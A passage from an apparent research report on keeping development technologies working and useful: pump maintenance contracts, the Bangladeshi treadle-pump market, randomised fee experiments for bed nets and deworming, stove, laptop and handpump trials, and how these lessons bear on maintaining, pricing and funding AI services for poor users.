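One alternative is to pay professionals for working pumps. FundiFix, a social enterprise in rural Kenya, has done this kind of work since 2015. REACH (2024), a water research programme, describes contracts in which a local company guarantees to repair a fault within three days. If the repair takes longer, the company loses money because the community gets a free month of service.

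REACH's *Enhancing climate resilience of water sanitation hygiene services in healthcare facilities* (2024) reports that FundiFix looked after 99 handpumps and 20 piped schemes in 2022 and made 612 repairs, 99 per cent of them within two days. With about five repairs per system, the results seem to depend more on fast repair than on the absence of faults. REACH reports that professionals repair handpumps in less than two days, compared with 43 days under community management. For a pump that runs for nine months between failures, this difference would raise the share of time it works from 86 to 99 per cent. Smith School's *From Rights to Results* (2022) summarises an earlier one-year trial in Kenya that came close to this, with 98 per cent of handpumps working.

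Companies elsewhere have also done well. Uptime's *Performance based funding for reliable rural water services* reports that water points worked more than 90 per cent of the time under providers in Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, Kenya and Uganda. Most of these figures come from organisations that support or promote such services, and companies may choose pumps that are easy to reach. But that choice alone would not easily explain a cut in repair time from weeks to days.

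A maintenance company may need much more money than users' fees bring in. REACH reports modelling for Kenya's Kitui County in which professional maintenance would cost about $0.20 per person per month and fees would cover 8 per cent of that. In a scheme serving 1,000 people, users would pay $192 of the $2,400 annual cost. Yet breakdowns can cost households more than the service does. REACH estimates that in the dry season a household with a broken handpump spends up to $0.38 a day extra on other water, or about $16 over 43 days. A year of professional maintenance for a family of five would cost $12. This rough comparison suggests that a subsidy can be worthwhile even though fees cover little of the cost.

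A repair service can also visit pumps before they break. Chengcheng Zhai and four other operations researchers modelled this in 2026 using 47,000 records from three charities, which maintained 3,584 pumps in Ethiopia, Malawi and the Central African Republic. They summarise the results in allAfrica's *Handpumps Bring Water to Rural African Communities, but Many Are Broken*. In the model, scheduled servicing reduced the time pumps were out of order by as much as 60 per cent in some settings. It cost the charities no more in total, because it prevented expensive breakdowns.

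A charity can wait for villagers to report breakdowns if they are rare and reliably reported, but regular visits do better where breakdowns are frequent, even if the charity knows little about each pump. The charity in Ethiopia ran a call centre, but many people without phones never reported their broken pumps. Zhai and colleagues concluded that a charity short of money would often do better to spend on spare parts and repair teams than on more data. These results come from a model, and the charities have yet to show that they can achieve them in the field.

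### What can go wrong with an AI service

Surveyors have counted working pumps, but nobody appears to have done the same for AI services. AI services also need upkeep, and some of their faults are much harder to see than a pump's.

| What changes | What users notice | Who can put it right |
|---|---|---|
| The provider retires the model version | The app stops, or its answers change | A programmer with access to the app |
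| The price rises or a discount ends | Nothing, until the money runs out | Whoever holds the budget |
| Pests, prices or treatment guidelines change | Often nothing | Somebody who knows the new facts |
| A phone breaks or the network fails | No answer | The user, a repair shop or the network company |
| Trained staff leave | Colleagues stop using the app | The employer |

A model does not wear out, but an app usually depends on a named version of one, and the provider eventually stops running that version. The app may then stop working if its only programmer left when the grant ended. If the provider automatically switches the app to a newer version, it will keep running but may behave differently. A newer model might follow the Kano team's instructions about needless tests better than GPT-4 did, but somebody would have to compare its advice with physicians' judgements again to find out.

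Accuracy can drift even when nobody touches the model. A crop-advice service that was right in March may be wrong by September because a new pest has arrived or the ministry has banned a pesticide. The repair formula needs another term for such faults:

share of time working = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time to notice + repair time).

Being able to update software quickly does little good if nobody tells the provider what is wrong. Villagers notice at once when a pump fails, but they may not notice when a crop service starts giving bad advice. Suppose the service gives good advice for nine months, then bad advice for three months before anyone notices, and the provider corrects it overnight. The service still works properly only 75 per cent of the time, the same as the pump that waited three months for a mechanic.

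A project could notice a decline in the service sooner by testing it every month, and after every change of model, on a set of local questions with answers that experts have checked. With 200 questions, chance typically moves a score of 90 per cent by about two points, so a fall to 80 per cent would stand out. With 20 questions, chance moves it by about seven points, so the same fall could easily be due to chance. The experts would have to update the answers as local facts changed, and a pilot budget may leave out this recurring cost.

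An AI service also depends on several things all working at once. If the health worker's phone works 95 per cent of the time, the network 90 per cent and the provider's computers 99.9 per cent, and the failures are independent, the worker can get an answer about 85 per cent of the time. More reliable computers at the provider would barely raise that figure, but a spare phone or a model that runs offline could raise it more. The water sector has similar experience with equipment that has more parts that can fail. *Comparative performance of rural water supplies during drought* reports that, during a drought in Ethiopia, about 75 per cent of handpumps worked but only 60 per cent of motorised boreholes, which are harder to repair.

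### Are open weights a right to repair?

Once a ministry has downloaded an open-weight model, no provider can withdraw that copy or change how it behaves. The ministry can keep a version it has tested, and a local firm can fine-tune the model after the original developer has lost interest. Open weights therefore give users something like the right to repair that village-level maintenance gave pump owners.

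Villages had the right to repair their pumps, and often a competent committee, but most lacked affordable repairs. A clinic with a copy of a model's weights may face a similar problem, because it also needs suitable computers, electricity, an engineer and somebody to fix security faults in the surrounding software. The weights are also harder to repair than a pump, because an engineer cannot look at a model's parameters and see which ones produced a wrong dose, as a mechanic can see which rod has snapped. The usual remedy is to collect better examples, train the model further and test it again. A donor that hands over the weights and leaves could claim to have empowered the clinic, as donors did with pumps, while leaving it with running and repair costs it cannot afford.

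The bill depends heavily on how many people use the service. Suppose a provider charges $0.002 per question, while running an open-weight model costs $2,000 a month for a rented server and $1,500 for part of an engineer's time. A project that receives 100,000 questions a month would pay the provider $200, or spend $3,500 to run its own model. Running its own would be cheaper only above 1.75 million questions a month. If ten similar projects shared the server and the engineer, each would pay $350 a month, which may be a reasonable price for protection against losing the service.

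Maintenance is much easier to share for AI models than for pumps, because one team's correction can serve several countries. FundiFix gains from looking after many pumps together, and a regional AI maintenance team could gain far more. A project can also rent an open-weight model from a hosting company, so it doesn't have to employ engineers who can run it. If that company raises its prices or closes, the project can move the same model to another host. An individual project can therefore avoid depending on one supplier, though whether a whole country should depend on foreign AI is a wider question.

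### What to settle before signing

Some of the terms in FundiFix's contracts would also suit AI. A funder could pay for each month of working service instead of for launching an app, set a deadline for correcting faults, and deduct money automatically when the supplier misses it. The contract would have to define "working". If it required only that the app respond, the supplier could meet it with wrong answers, just as a trickle of contaminated water passed the first test in Malawi. The contract should also set a minimum speed, a maximum annual downtime, and a minimum score on the local test questions.

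When a provider plans to retire a model version, the project needs notice and a period when both versions run. Staff can then test both on the same questions and rewrite the instructions if the new one does worse. Six months might be enough for a farming app, though a medical service may need longer if physicians have to examine patients again. The contract should also limit price increases during its term, since a ministry may have to fix its budget a year ahead.

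A project can realistically switch suppliers only if it can take what it needs with it, including the app's instructions, the local documents the app searches, the test questions with their checked answers, and any examples collected for fine-tuning. A supplier that has fine-tuned its own closed model will probably not hand over the resulting weights, so another company would need the examples to repeat the work. The project should also own the phone number or messaging account that people use to reach the service, because it could otherwise lose its users when it switches.

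Conversation records need more care because they may reveal patients' illnesses or farmers' debts. The contract should specify which records the project may pass to a new supplier, whose permission it needs, what format the records must be in, and when the old supplier must delete its copies. The project could rehearse the move once a year by running its test questions through a second supplier's model. This would reveal missing files while the first supplier could still provide them, and show how much quality the project would lose by switching.

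A single clinic is unlikely to get such terms from a large AI company. A health ministry buying for every clinic, or a group of funders using the same contract for all their grants, would have a better chance. These terms are easiest to negotiate before the service opens, since a supplier that already holds the users' records and the service's telephone number has little reason to make leaving easy. Somebody also has to set money aside for the switch, because a project that must suddenly change supplier may have no grant left to pay for it.

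## When did markets reach poor users, and when did they fail?

If shopkeepers and mechanics can make a living from a technology, they have a reason to keep it working after the grant runs out. Paul Polak built his career on that idea, founding International Development Enterprises (IDE), an American non-profit that sold cheap irrigation equipment to small farmers. In a 2010 essay for Design Observer, he argued that the appropriate technology movement died because "well-intentioned tinkerers" led it instead of entrepreneurs. He recalled meeting a young engineer on a flight who was designing a tool carrier for African farmers but couldn't tell him what it cost.

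Polak wanted designers to start from a price that customers would pay and work backwards. Urs Heierli, who had run Swiss aid in Bangladesh and India, turned this into a specification in *Poverty Alleviation as a Business* (Heierli, 2000), a study to which Polak contributed. Products should cost at most half as much as the conventional equivalent, earn the buyer at least 100 per cent of the purchase price every year, and be able to sell a million units worldwide.

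This explains a lot. Most farmers could not afford the tool carrier, and designing to a village's budget would have ruled out a $14,000 merry-go-round. But Polak sold the kind of product he was recommending, and he based his claim that the others failed on an impression. He wrote that, "as far as I know", only a handful of the movement's tools had reached more than 10,000 people who needed them. Nobody kept records that could confirm or refute this.

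### A pump for the price of a sack of rice

Polak's best evidence is the treadle pump. A farmer stands on two poles and shifts his weight from one foot to the other, as on a step machine. Each pole drives a plunger in a metal cylinder, and the plungers alternate, so the water flows almost continuously. The pump works by suction, so it cannot lift water much more than seven metres, but much of Bangladesh has groundwater that shallow. From a depth of about three and a half metres, it delivers roughly a litre a second, and it can irrigate half an acre.

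The Los Angeles Times (1995) credited the idea for the pump to a Bangladeshi farmer named Deb. Heierli writes that the local inventor's cement pump did not really work, and credits the present design to Gunnar Barnes, a Norwegian engineer at the charity Rangpur Dinajpur Rural Service. Barnes and his colleagues wanted the pump to cost no more than a sack of rice. A charity's engineers therefore designed Polak's best example in the way he recommended.

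The charity began making treadle pumps in 1980. It sold them at half price and employed about 200 extension workers to promote them, but by 1984 it was selling only 7,000 a year. According to the Water and Sanitation Program's *The Treadle Pump Story* (2000), which IDE co-produced, the charity lacked factories and a national sales network. IDE was then promoting a rival, the hand-operated rower pump. In 1986 the Bangladesh Tobacco Company, which bought from small farmers and supplied them with equipment on credit, tested 75 pumps of each kind. The farmers preferred the treadle pump, so IDE switched to it.

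IDE recruited manufacturers and village dealers and trained thousands of well drillers to install the pumps. Heierli gives the profit each of them made.

| | Work | Profit on one pump |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Makes the metal pump head, which sells for about $5 | $0.50 |
| Dealer | Sells the pump and pipes for about $24 | $3 |
| Installer | Sinks the well and fits the pump in a day or two | $2 to $6 |

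An installed pump cost farmers between $20 and $26 in 2000, when the smallest diesel pump cost at least $180. About two thirds of the installed price was for the well. IDE tried narrower pipe, found to its surprise that this made pumping easier, and cut the installed cost by a fifth.

Although the treadle pump was cheap, IDE learned from market studies after two years that most small farmers had never heard of it. It hired actors for 200 village performances, each with an audience of about 5,000, and then made a feature film for about $25,000. In the film, a poor man cannot pay his daughter's dowry until he buys a pump on credit. Halfway through, the projectionist stopped the film so the audience could try real pumps. IDE also set up 300 demonstration plots where a dealer could take a doubtful customer to question another farmer.

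Customers also changed IDE's mind about quality. It had insisted on durable pumps, but when it offered three grades, about half of buyers chose the cheapest, which lasted around two years instead of seven. They saved only about $1.50, going by the Water and Sanitation Program's prices. Polak came to think they were right, because a farmer with almost no cash could buy the cheap pump now and replace it with income from the first harvests.

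Treadle pump sales passed 100,000 a year in the early 1990s, and IDE put the total by 2000 at 1.3 million, though nobody had counted the pumps. In *Pedaling out of Poverty*, Shah, Alam and colleagues used surveys of manufacturers to estimate that Bangladesh had bought more than a million, of which 700,000 to 800,000 were probably still in use.

They also surveyed about 2,400 households in Bangladesh, eastern India and Nepal, 300 of which owned treadle pumps. They estimated that a pump raised a household's net income by $50 to $500 a year, most often by about $100. This estimate matches what Polak told reporters, for example in VOA's *Activist Paul Polak Inspires Others with Low Tech Solutions for Poverty*. However, IDE and its Swiss donor supported the research, which compared owners with non-owners instead of giving out pumps at random. The first buyers tended to have more land, money and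 knowledge than neighbours without pumps, so they might have earned more anyway. Even if the pump caused only half of the typical $100 gain, it would have paid for itself in about six months.

### Who paid for the market?

Farmers paid for their pumps, but aid funded most of the promotion that persuaded them to buy. In *Capacity Building for the Dissemination of Water and Irrigation Technologies*, an evaluation for the US Agency for International Development, Downing (2000) called IDE "highly dependent" on Swiss aid. Heierli puts the Swiss contribution at about $7 million over 15 years. The OPEC Fund (2023) cites an estimate of $10 million from donors and $40 million from farmers. Polak put these amounts at $12 million and $37.5 million in Post Carbon Institute's *The power of a radically affordable irrigation pump*.

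Spread over 1.3 million pumps, these totals come to between $5 and $9 of aid per pump. That may understate the support, since the totals may leave out the first charity's half-price sales. IDE dealt directly with only about a quarter of the market. If aid had produced only those sales, it would have cost between $22 and $37 a pump, as much as the pump itself or more. The real figure must lie between these two ranges, because IDE's films also helped sell pumps for manufacturers that had never worked with it.

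Estimates of the return vary even more. Heierli puts farmers' extra earnings at over $100 million a year, while Downing puts them at $120 million for the whole period from 1986 to 1999. Downing's lower figure is still ten times the largest estimate of the aid.

Heierli argues that companies didn't make this investment because any village workshop could copy the pump. A firm that paid for films and demonstrations would have had to charge more to recover the cost, and its competitors would have undercut it. A soft-drink maker can spread such costs over years of repeat sales by adding a fraction of a cent to each bottle, but a farmer buys a pump only once. Heierli found thin profits in nearly all the product markets he studied, from latrines to roofing tiles. The exception was a tree-planting programme in Bangladesh, where farmers were reluctant to take even free saplings in 1986 but later paid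 about ten cents each.

In 1990, IDE withdrew from the two districts with the highest sales to test whether the market would work without its support. The Water and Sanitation Program reports that flimsy pumps flooded the market, customers lost confidence and sales fell, so IDE went back. People involved still disagreed about whether the cause was the withdrawal or IDE's earlier decision to stop acting as a wholesaler. Another history, which Shah and colleagues quote, suggests that customers were moving to cheaper sellers. Sales by IDE's partners fell by more than 40 per cent between 1988 and 1990, while their competitors' sales more than quadrupled.

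Good marketing did not always sell the product. IDE used much the same methods for a drinking-water pump, the Janani, and hoped to install 15,000, but had installed only 3,442 by July 2000. To explain the shortfall, Downing pointed to the discovery of arsenic in the groundwater and to at least 15 similar pumps already on sale. Ashden's *International Development Enterprises India (IDEI) / Pedalling farmers out of poverty* (2009) reported sales of over 750,000 treadle pumps in India, far below the potential of nearly ten million that IDE had seen in eastern India and Nepal.

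The pump's success also helped make it obsolete, because some owners earned enough to buy diesel pumps, whose price in Bangladesh had fallen from about $500 in 1984 to $175. Engineering for Change (2024) found no evidence that IDE still promotes the treadle pump, and says IDE has moved on to solar pumps and other irrigation equipment.

### Why phone companies needed less help

Mobile phones spread much further than treadle pumps, although the first ones were expensive devices designed for business people in rich countries. This counts against a strict reading of Polak's thesis. Manufacturers did later make much cheaper handsets, but phone companies also changed how people paid, by selling prepaid airtime in tiny amounts. Heierli describes the same method in village shops that sell shampoo by the sachet and cigarettes one at a time. Poor customers often pay more per unit this way, but they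 never need much cash at once.

A phone company also earns money every time a customer makes a call, so it can afford to advertise and to put up masts in places where they will take years to pay for themselves. Heierli compares this to European gas companies, which promoted gas stoves and gave free cooking lessons because each new stove meant years of gas bills. No company earns money from a farmer's continued use of a treadle pump.

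Mobile money grew out of the same business. Safaricom, Kenya's largest phone company, launched M-Pesa in 2007. Customers give cash to a local shopkeeper and send the credit by text message for a small fee, and the recipient collects cash from another shop. The developers first tested it for repaying small loans, but found that people wanted to send money to one another. Aid helped here too, since Britain's aid department shared the development costs with Vodafone, which part-owned Safaricom. After that, fees could cover the shopkeepers' commissions and expansion, because a worker in Nairobi could see at once that the money had reached her parents.

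### When a small fee kept people away

By the 1990s, many aid agencies wanted health programmes to charge users as well. A fee would bring in money, and supporters also thought it would keep products away from people who did not intend to use them. Two experiments in Kenya tested this by setting prices at random.

In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing*, Cohen and Dupas (2010) worked with 16 prenatal clinics that offered pregnant women insecticide-treated bed nets, which protect against malaria, at one of four prices. These ranged from nothing to $0.60, which was still a 90 per cent discount. Raising the price from zero to $0.60 reduced the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points. Cohen and Dupas estimated that only a quarter of the women who would take a free net would buy one at $0.75, the usual subsidised price in the area.

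Charging a fee did not seem to select the women who would use the net. When researchers visited a sample at home a few months later, women who had received free nets were no less likely to be using them than women who had paid. To check whether paying in itself makes people value a net, Cohen and Dupas also surprised some buyers with a lottery that refunded part or all of the price. The refund made no significant difference to use. Women who paid more were also no sicker, judging by their blood tests. The estimates of use are imprecise because few women bought nets at the higher prices, but a small difference in use could not have made up for the large fall in uptake.

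The model behind the experiment shows how large a subsidy should be:

best subsidy per net = benefit to other people × (extra nets hung ÷ extra nets acquired).

A net protects the neighbours too, because it kills mosquitoes that would otherwise spread the disease. Suppose this protection is worth $5 per hung net. The subsidy should then be $5 per net if families hang every extra net, but only $2.50 if they use half of them for fishing. In the experiment, people hung nearly all the extra nets they acquired, so there was little waste to justify a fee.

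Kremer and Miguel, in *The Illusion of Sustainability*, studied pills against intestinal worms, which infected more than 90 per cent of the pupils in one Kenyan district. Fifty schools had been giving out the pills free. In 2001 a charity began charging families at 25 of them, chosen at random. The fee averaged just over $0.30 a child, about a fifth of what the treatment cost, and it cut the number of children treated by 80 per cent. Most of that drop came from charging anything, and the size of the fee hardly mattered.

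The charity also tried persuasion, but lessons about washing hands and wearing shoes did not change children's behaviour, and asking people in advance whether they would take the pills had no effect on whether they did. Families who knew more people at schools that had started treatment early were less likely to accept it. Kremer and Miguel suggest that these families learned from their friends how small a share of the benefit they would get. About three quarters of it goes to other people, because a treated child spreads fewer worms.

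J-PAL, a research centre that runs such experiments, says the bed-net study and similar work helped shift policy towards lower fees for preventive health products.

### What buyers can see

The contrast between farmers who paid $25 for a pump and pregnant women who would not pay $0.60 for a net comes partly from judging the two by different standards. Bangladesh had about 12.5 million small farmers, so even 1.3 million pumps reached at most about one in ten of them, after 15 years of promotion. That would be a great success for a business, but a malaria programme that reached one household in ten would protect few families and do little to stop mosquitoes spreading the disease.

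The products also differ in who gains and how soon they can tell. A family buys when

the benefit it expects for itself ≥ the price, and it has the cash.

Society gains when

the family's benefit + the benefit to others ≥ the cost.

Suppose a worm treatment costs $1.50 and is worth $1 to the child's family and $3 to everyone else. The treatment is worth providing, but no family that understood these figures would pay the full cost. A family that recognized only half of its own benefit would not pay even $0.60.

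| | Who gains? | How soon can the buyer tell? | What happened when people had to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treadle pump | Mostly the buyer | At the first harvest | Farmers bought about a million |
| Mobile money | Sender and recipient | Within minutes | Fees paid for expansion |
| Bed net | The family and its neighbours | Hard to tell, since nobody sees the malaria that a net prevents | Uptake fell by 60 percentage points |
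| Worm treatment | Mostly other people | Over months, while side effects come at once | Treatment fell by 80 per cent |

Markets therefore suit products whose benefits are easy to see and go mainly to the buyer, while products that mainly help others, or help in ways buyers cannot observe, need a subsidy. Bed nets show that visible benefits to the buyer are not quite enough for a market to work. Kenyans knew about nets, and the benefit to a mother and baby is large, so Cohen and Dupas suspect that many women lacked the cash. Unlike a pump, which soon earns back its price, a net does not bring in money.

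The rule also allows aid in a working market. IDE's donors mostly paid to inform people and train installers, rather than to subsidize pumps. This approach suited a product that would repay its buyer. A film that honestly explained who benefits from worm treatment might have reduced demand for it.

### Which AI services can sell themselves?

A chatbot that drafts a letter or explains a school exercise meets the test for a market, because the user benefits and can see the result. Companies also offer free versions. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has reached users much faster than the internet did, and that the share of firms using AI in developing countries has risen rapidly to match the American rate.

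Even so, AI use is spreading unevenly. Low-income countries still account for less than one per cent of ChatGPT use. The World Bank also reports wide gaps in AI use between small and large firms, especially for complex uses. Firms that do not use AI mainly cite lack of knowledge and high cost, and lack of information and finance also keeps firms from expanding its use. Bangladeshi farmers who had never heard of the treadle pump, or could not find $25, faced the same two obstacles.

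Device ownership is another limit. Many more people in developing countries own a mobile phone than a smartphone, and in low-income countries many own no phone at all. A service that answers spoken questions over an ordinary call can reach people with basic phones, who cannot use a chatbot app.

For people who are online but short of money, AI can be cheaper than the web. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?*, Björkegren, Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed about 40,000 questions that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone asked a chatbot, and compared its answers with web search results for the same questions. A web page used thousands of times as much data as a chatbot's short text reply. Loading a thousand search results cost $2.41 in data alone, while a thousand AI answers cost $0.30 in total. Other teachers, who did not know which answers came from AI, rated the AI answers as more helpful and more often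 correct.

AI prices have kept falling. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score drops about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Within 18 months, it cost 0.04 cents. Those savings apply to the model, but a service for poor users has other costs.

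### What a year of advice might cost

A hypothetical crop-advice service has 50,000 regular users, who each ask 100 questions a year. The model costs $0.002 a question. Agronomists to keep the information up to date, staff to test the answers, and advertising cost another $150,000 a year in total. A spoken question takes a three-minute call, with airtime at two cents a minute and the software that turns speech into text and back at one cent. All these prices are illustrative.

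| Yearly cost per user | Text message | Phone call |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Speech software | – | $3.00 |
| Data or airtime | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| Staff, testing and advertising | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total | $3.30 | $12.20 |

If the model and the speech software became 13 times cheaper, the text service would still cost about $3.12 per user a year, a saving of 18 cents, and the phone service about $9.25. The number of users affects the cost far more. With 5,000 users instead of 50,000, each user's share of the staff costs would be $30, and the text service would cost $30.30 a year, more than an installed treadle pump.

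People who have no smartphone or cannot read are the most likely to need the phone service, but they would also be the most expensive to serve. By Heierli's standard, advice that costs $12.20 should raise a farmer's income by at least twice that. One good tip about where to sell tomatoes might earn that much, and the farmer would know by the end of market day. Advice on preventing a plant disease might be worth more, but a farmer whose crop stays healthy cannot tell whether the advice prevented the disease.

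### Who would pay?

A phone company is a natural candidate to offer the voice service. It would receive the $6 spent on airtime, and an extra call on an underused network costs it little. If it gave the airtime away, the yearly cost would fall to $6.20 per user. It might do so to keep customers who would also make ordinary calls and send money, much as the gas companies gave cooking lessons.

Seed and fertiliser companies also stand to gain when poor farmers get pumps. Shah's survey and related work persuaded Heierli that farmers who could irrigate bought more seeds and chemicals, with roughly the most successful quarter spending an extra $25 a year, so he wanted these companies to help promote pumps. Funding advice creates a greater conflict of interest than promoting pumps, because a company can use the advice to steer farmers towards its own products. If a sponsored chatbot recommends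 an unnecessary spray, the sponsor may profit and the farmer would struggle to notice.

In the illustrative figures, a free model from an AI company would save the service only 20 cents per user. Someone would still have to collect local information, check the answers and tell farmers the service exists. A firm that did this would face the same problem as a pump maker that paid for films. Once farmers had learned to ask an AI for advice, they could switch to a competitor's free chatbot.

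Governments and donors could therefore do most good by paying for what every supplier needs, such as local data, independent tests and public demonstrations. Independent tests matter more for AI than they did for pumps because users may not notice bad advice, whereas farmers soon found out when a badly copied pump failed. Competition alone may then reward the service that sounds most confident. Published test results would give buyers a guide similar to IDE's three grades of pump.

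When a tool mainly benefits people other than its user, public money should cover the user's fee as well. A tuberculosis screening tool protects the people an untreated patient would have infected, and a warning about cattle disease protects the neighbours' herds. Governments can also promise to buy products that nobody has invented yet, but a text service like the one above needs no new invention. Serving 50,000 people would cost $165,000 a year, or $3.30 each, and collecting that fee might use up a good part of the revenue.

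A ministry could settle whether to charge by running an experiment like the one in Kenya's clinics. It could randomly assign districts to get the service free, for $1 a year or for $3 a year, then check a year later who still used it. It would also need to compare harvests in these districts with harvests in districts without the service, since continued use does not prove that the service helps.

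## Did the technologies that people received improve their lives?

People can adopt a device and keep it working without being any better off. The most reliable way to measure the benefit is to choose by lottery who gets the device first and compare winners with losers, because the two groups are otherwise alike on average.

For the average household that receives an offer,

benefit = share of households that use the device properly × benefit of proper use.

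Because a laboratory test measures only the last term, its result can be correct even when a trial in ordinary homes shows that the product of all the terms is close to zero.

### A cleaner stove in India

*Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) tested a typical product of the appropriate technology movement, a mud stove with an enclosed fire and a chimney. Villagers could build the stove from local materials for about $12.50. India's Appropriate Rural Technology Institute had designed it, and in the laboratory it burned less wood and let less smoke into the room than a traditional stove. The charity Gram Vikas offered it to villagers in Orissa, one of India's poorest states, in return for mud, labour and about $0.75.

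The study covered 2,575 households in 44 villages. A public lottery in each village chose a third of the households to get stoves first, starting in September 2006. Another third began getting theirs in 2009, and the rest waited until the end of the study. Researchers followed the households for four years, testing people's lungs and measuring the carbon monoxide in their breath, which shows how much smoke they have recently inhaled.

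Winning the lottery raised the share of households with one of the new stoves by 62 percentage points, but it raised the share with one in good condition by only 36 points. The stoves' mud cracks and their chimneys clog, and many families did not repair or clean them. Even among owners of stoves in good condition, about 40 per cent reported that they did not clean and use them properly. Families also kept using their old stoves. In the first year, winners cooked about 3.5 more of their 14 weekly meals on a clean stove in good condition than losers did. By the third year, the difference was only 1.8 meals.

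Hanna and colleagues found that the main cooks in households that won stoves had 7.5 per cent less carbon monoxide in their breath in the first year, but no detectable difference after that. They found no improvement in lung function, coughs, birth weight or infant deaths. The winners burned as much wood as before and spent more time on repairs, although they said they were satisfied with the stoves.

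An earlier trial in Guatemala, where fieldworkers inspected every stove weekly and arranged repairs, cut women's carbon monoxide exposure by about 60 per cent. The Guatemalan stove cost $100 to $150, so it may have been better, but differences in use could explain most of the gap between the two results. Indian families used their stove for about a quarter of their meals, and properly perhaps three fifths of the time. If proper use at every meal would also have cut exposure by 60 per cent, their actual use would have cut it by 0.25 × 0.6 × 60 per cent, or 9 per cent, which is close to the 7.5 per cent that the researchers measured.

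About 86 per cent of the first winners said that Gram Vikas or a paid village promoter had taught them about the stove. In the fourth year Gram Vikas also repaired or rebuilt many of the stoves, and families went back to using them for about four extra meals a week. Smoke exposure still did not fall measurably, so upkeep was probably not the only problem. Hanna and colleagues point out that if the study had ended after a year, they would have projected that the early benefit would last for several more years.

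### A laptop for every pupil in Peru

The One Laptop per Child programme supplied schools in 40 countries with the XO, a cheap laptop designed for it. Peru's government introduced the XO in rural primary schools, choosing at random which schools would get laptops first. *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2017) studied 318 of these schools after 15 months. The programme had raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18, but had not improved academic performance or enrolment.

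Teachers might have needed more time to learn how to use the laptops, so Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025) used ten years of data from 531 schools for *Laptops in the Long Run*. Their summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (2026), reports that any gain in second-grade exam results was at most 0.05 standard deviations. A gain of that size would put a pupil from the middle of the class ahead of 52 per cent of pupils instead of 50. The programme reduced the share of pupils who moved up a grade each year by one percentage point. It had no detectable effect on how many finished secondary school or went to university.

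The government began giving the comparison schools some laptops in 2011, and by 2019 those schools had 0.4 laptops per pupil. This would tend to hide a benefit, but Cueto and colleagues found the same results for older pupils and earlier years, when the difference in access was larger.

Unlike the stoves, the laptops got some regular use, but mostly not for schoolwork. Pupils used them more at home and became better at operating an XO, but not at using the internet, and they scored no higher on tests of language, memory or reasoning. Teachers were supposed to receive 40 hours of training. Those in the laptop schools were 35 percentage points more likely to have had some, but their digital skills were no better and they used computers only slightly more in class. The programme lacked teachers who knew how to use a laptop in a mathematics lesson. Economists call the other things a technology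 needs to be useful its complements.

A technology may also fail to help people who lack the money to make use of it. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* describes a randomised study in rural Kenya in which households with a new electricity connection were no better off after 16 or 32 months. Some could afford only one light bulb, and few could buy the appliances that might have helped them earn more.

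### Clean at the pump, dirty at home

The Mozambican handpumps largely worked as engineers would want. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American government aid agency, spent $12.9 million on a plan to install 615 boreholes with handpumps, set up water committees and train 8,400 people in hygiene. It expected less illness and more time for productive work. Researchers from Stanford University and Virginia Tech surveyed more than 1,500 households in 2011 and more than 1,800 in 2013. Because the villages that got pumps were not chosen by lottery, the researchers compared changes there with changes in villages without new pumps in the same districts. MCC's *Increasing Access to Safer Water in Rural Mozambique* (2014) summarises the results.

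In the villages with new pumps, the share of households using a handpump rose from 9.1 to 77.6 per cent. Collecting 20 litres of water took 55 minutes less, mainly because the queues were shorter. But reported illness among children under five did not fall, and incomes did not rise.

The water was clean when it left the pump, but almost half of the samples researchers tested in people's homes had dangerous levels of contamination. Water straight from the traditional wells was about as bad, with 39 per cent of those wells highly contaminated. The hygiene training had not changed how people washed their hands. About a fifth of households still used unprotected wells, and fewer than half of the households more than 1.2 kilometres from a pump used it.

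MCC had assumed that cleaner water at the source would mean cleaner drinking water at home. In *Understand the program logic*, MCC conceded that researchers already knew water could be contaminated during storage and that it should have designed the programme to account for this. A better pump could not have fixed this problem, though a covered container might have helped. The main comparison covered only 15 villages with pumps and 23 without, so the researchers could have missed a modest health benefit.

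The pumps had some benefits, even though they did not measurably raise incomes or improve health. They saved time, mostly for women and young people, who spent it on housework, rest, family and farm work. These people evidently valued the extra time. Fewer households also said that fetching water kept children from school.

### Does technology amplify what people already have?

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft's research lab in India, concluded from projects like these that technology amplifies the abilities and intentions that people and institutions already have (*Geek Heresy*, 2015). On this view, laptops help a good school but cannot fix a bad one, and giving everyone the same tool tends to widen the gaps between people.

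A tool can instead substitute for an ability its user lacks. Suppose one health worker correctly diagnoses 80 of every 100 patients and another correctly diagnoses 50. A tool that improved each worker's result by a tenth would raise them to 88 and 55, widening the gap from 30 patients to 33. But if the tool could correctly diagnose 70 patients by itself and the weaker worker followed it, the gap would shrink to 10.

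A Kenyan experiment with AI supports Toyama's argument. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners for five months and gave a random selection of them an adviser built on GPT-4. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on their businesses. But owners who had already been doing well did just over 15 per cent better with it, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of about 3.5 per cent, which is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in small businesses' results.

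Otis and colleagues traced the difference to which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out. The weaker owners' questions and the advice they received were no worse. A chatbot may give a struggling shopkeeper five ideas, two of them good, but the shopkeeper lacks the judgement to tell which two. The evidence for this difference between owners is weaker than the evidence for the average effect, because it comes from comparing parts of the sample. The HBS AI Institute's summary of the later journal version gives the number of entrepreneurs as just over 300, so the groups may have been quite small.

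A trial of a mathematics tutor in Ghana suggests the opposite. Pupils use the tutor, Rori, through WhatsApp. It offers more than 500 short lessons, gives a hint and then a worked solution when pupils are stuck, and uses language models to interpret what they type. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024) tested Rori in 11 schools in the Rising Academies network, which created it. Five schools, chosen at random, lent pupils phones to use Rori for two half-hour study periods a week. The other six carried on as usual.

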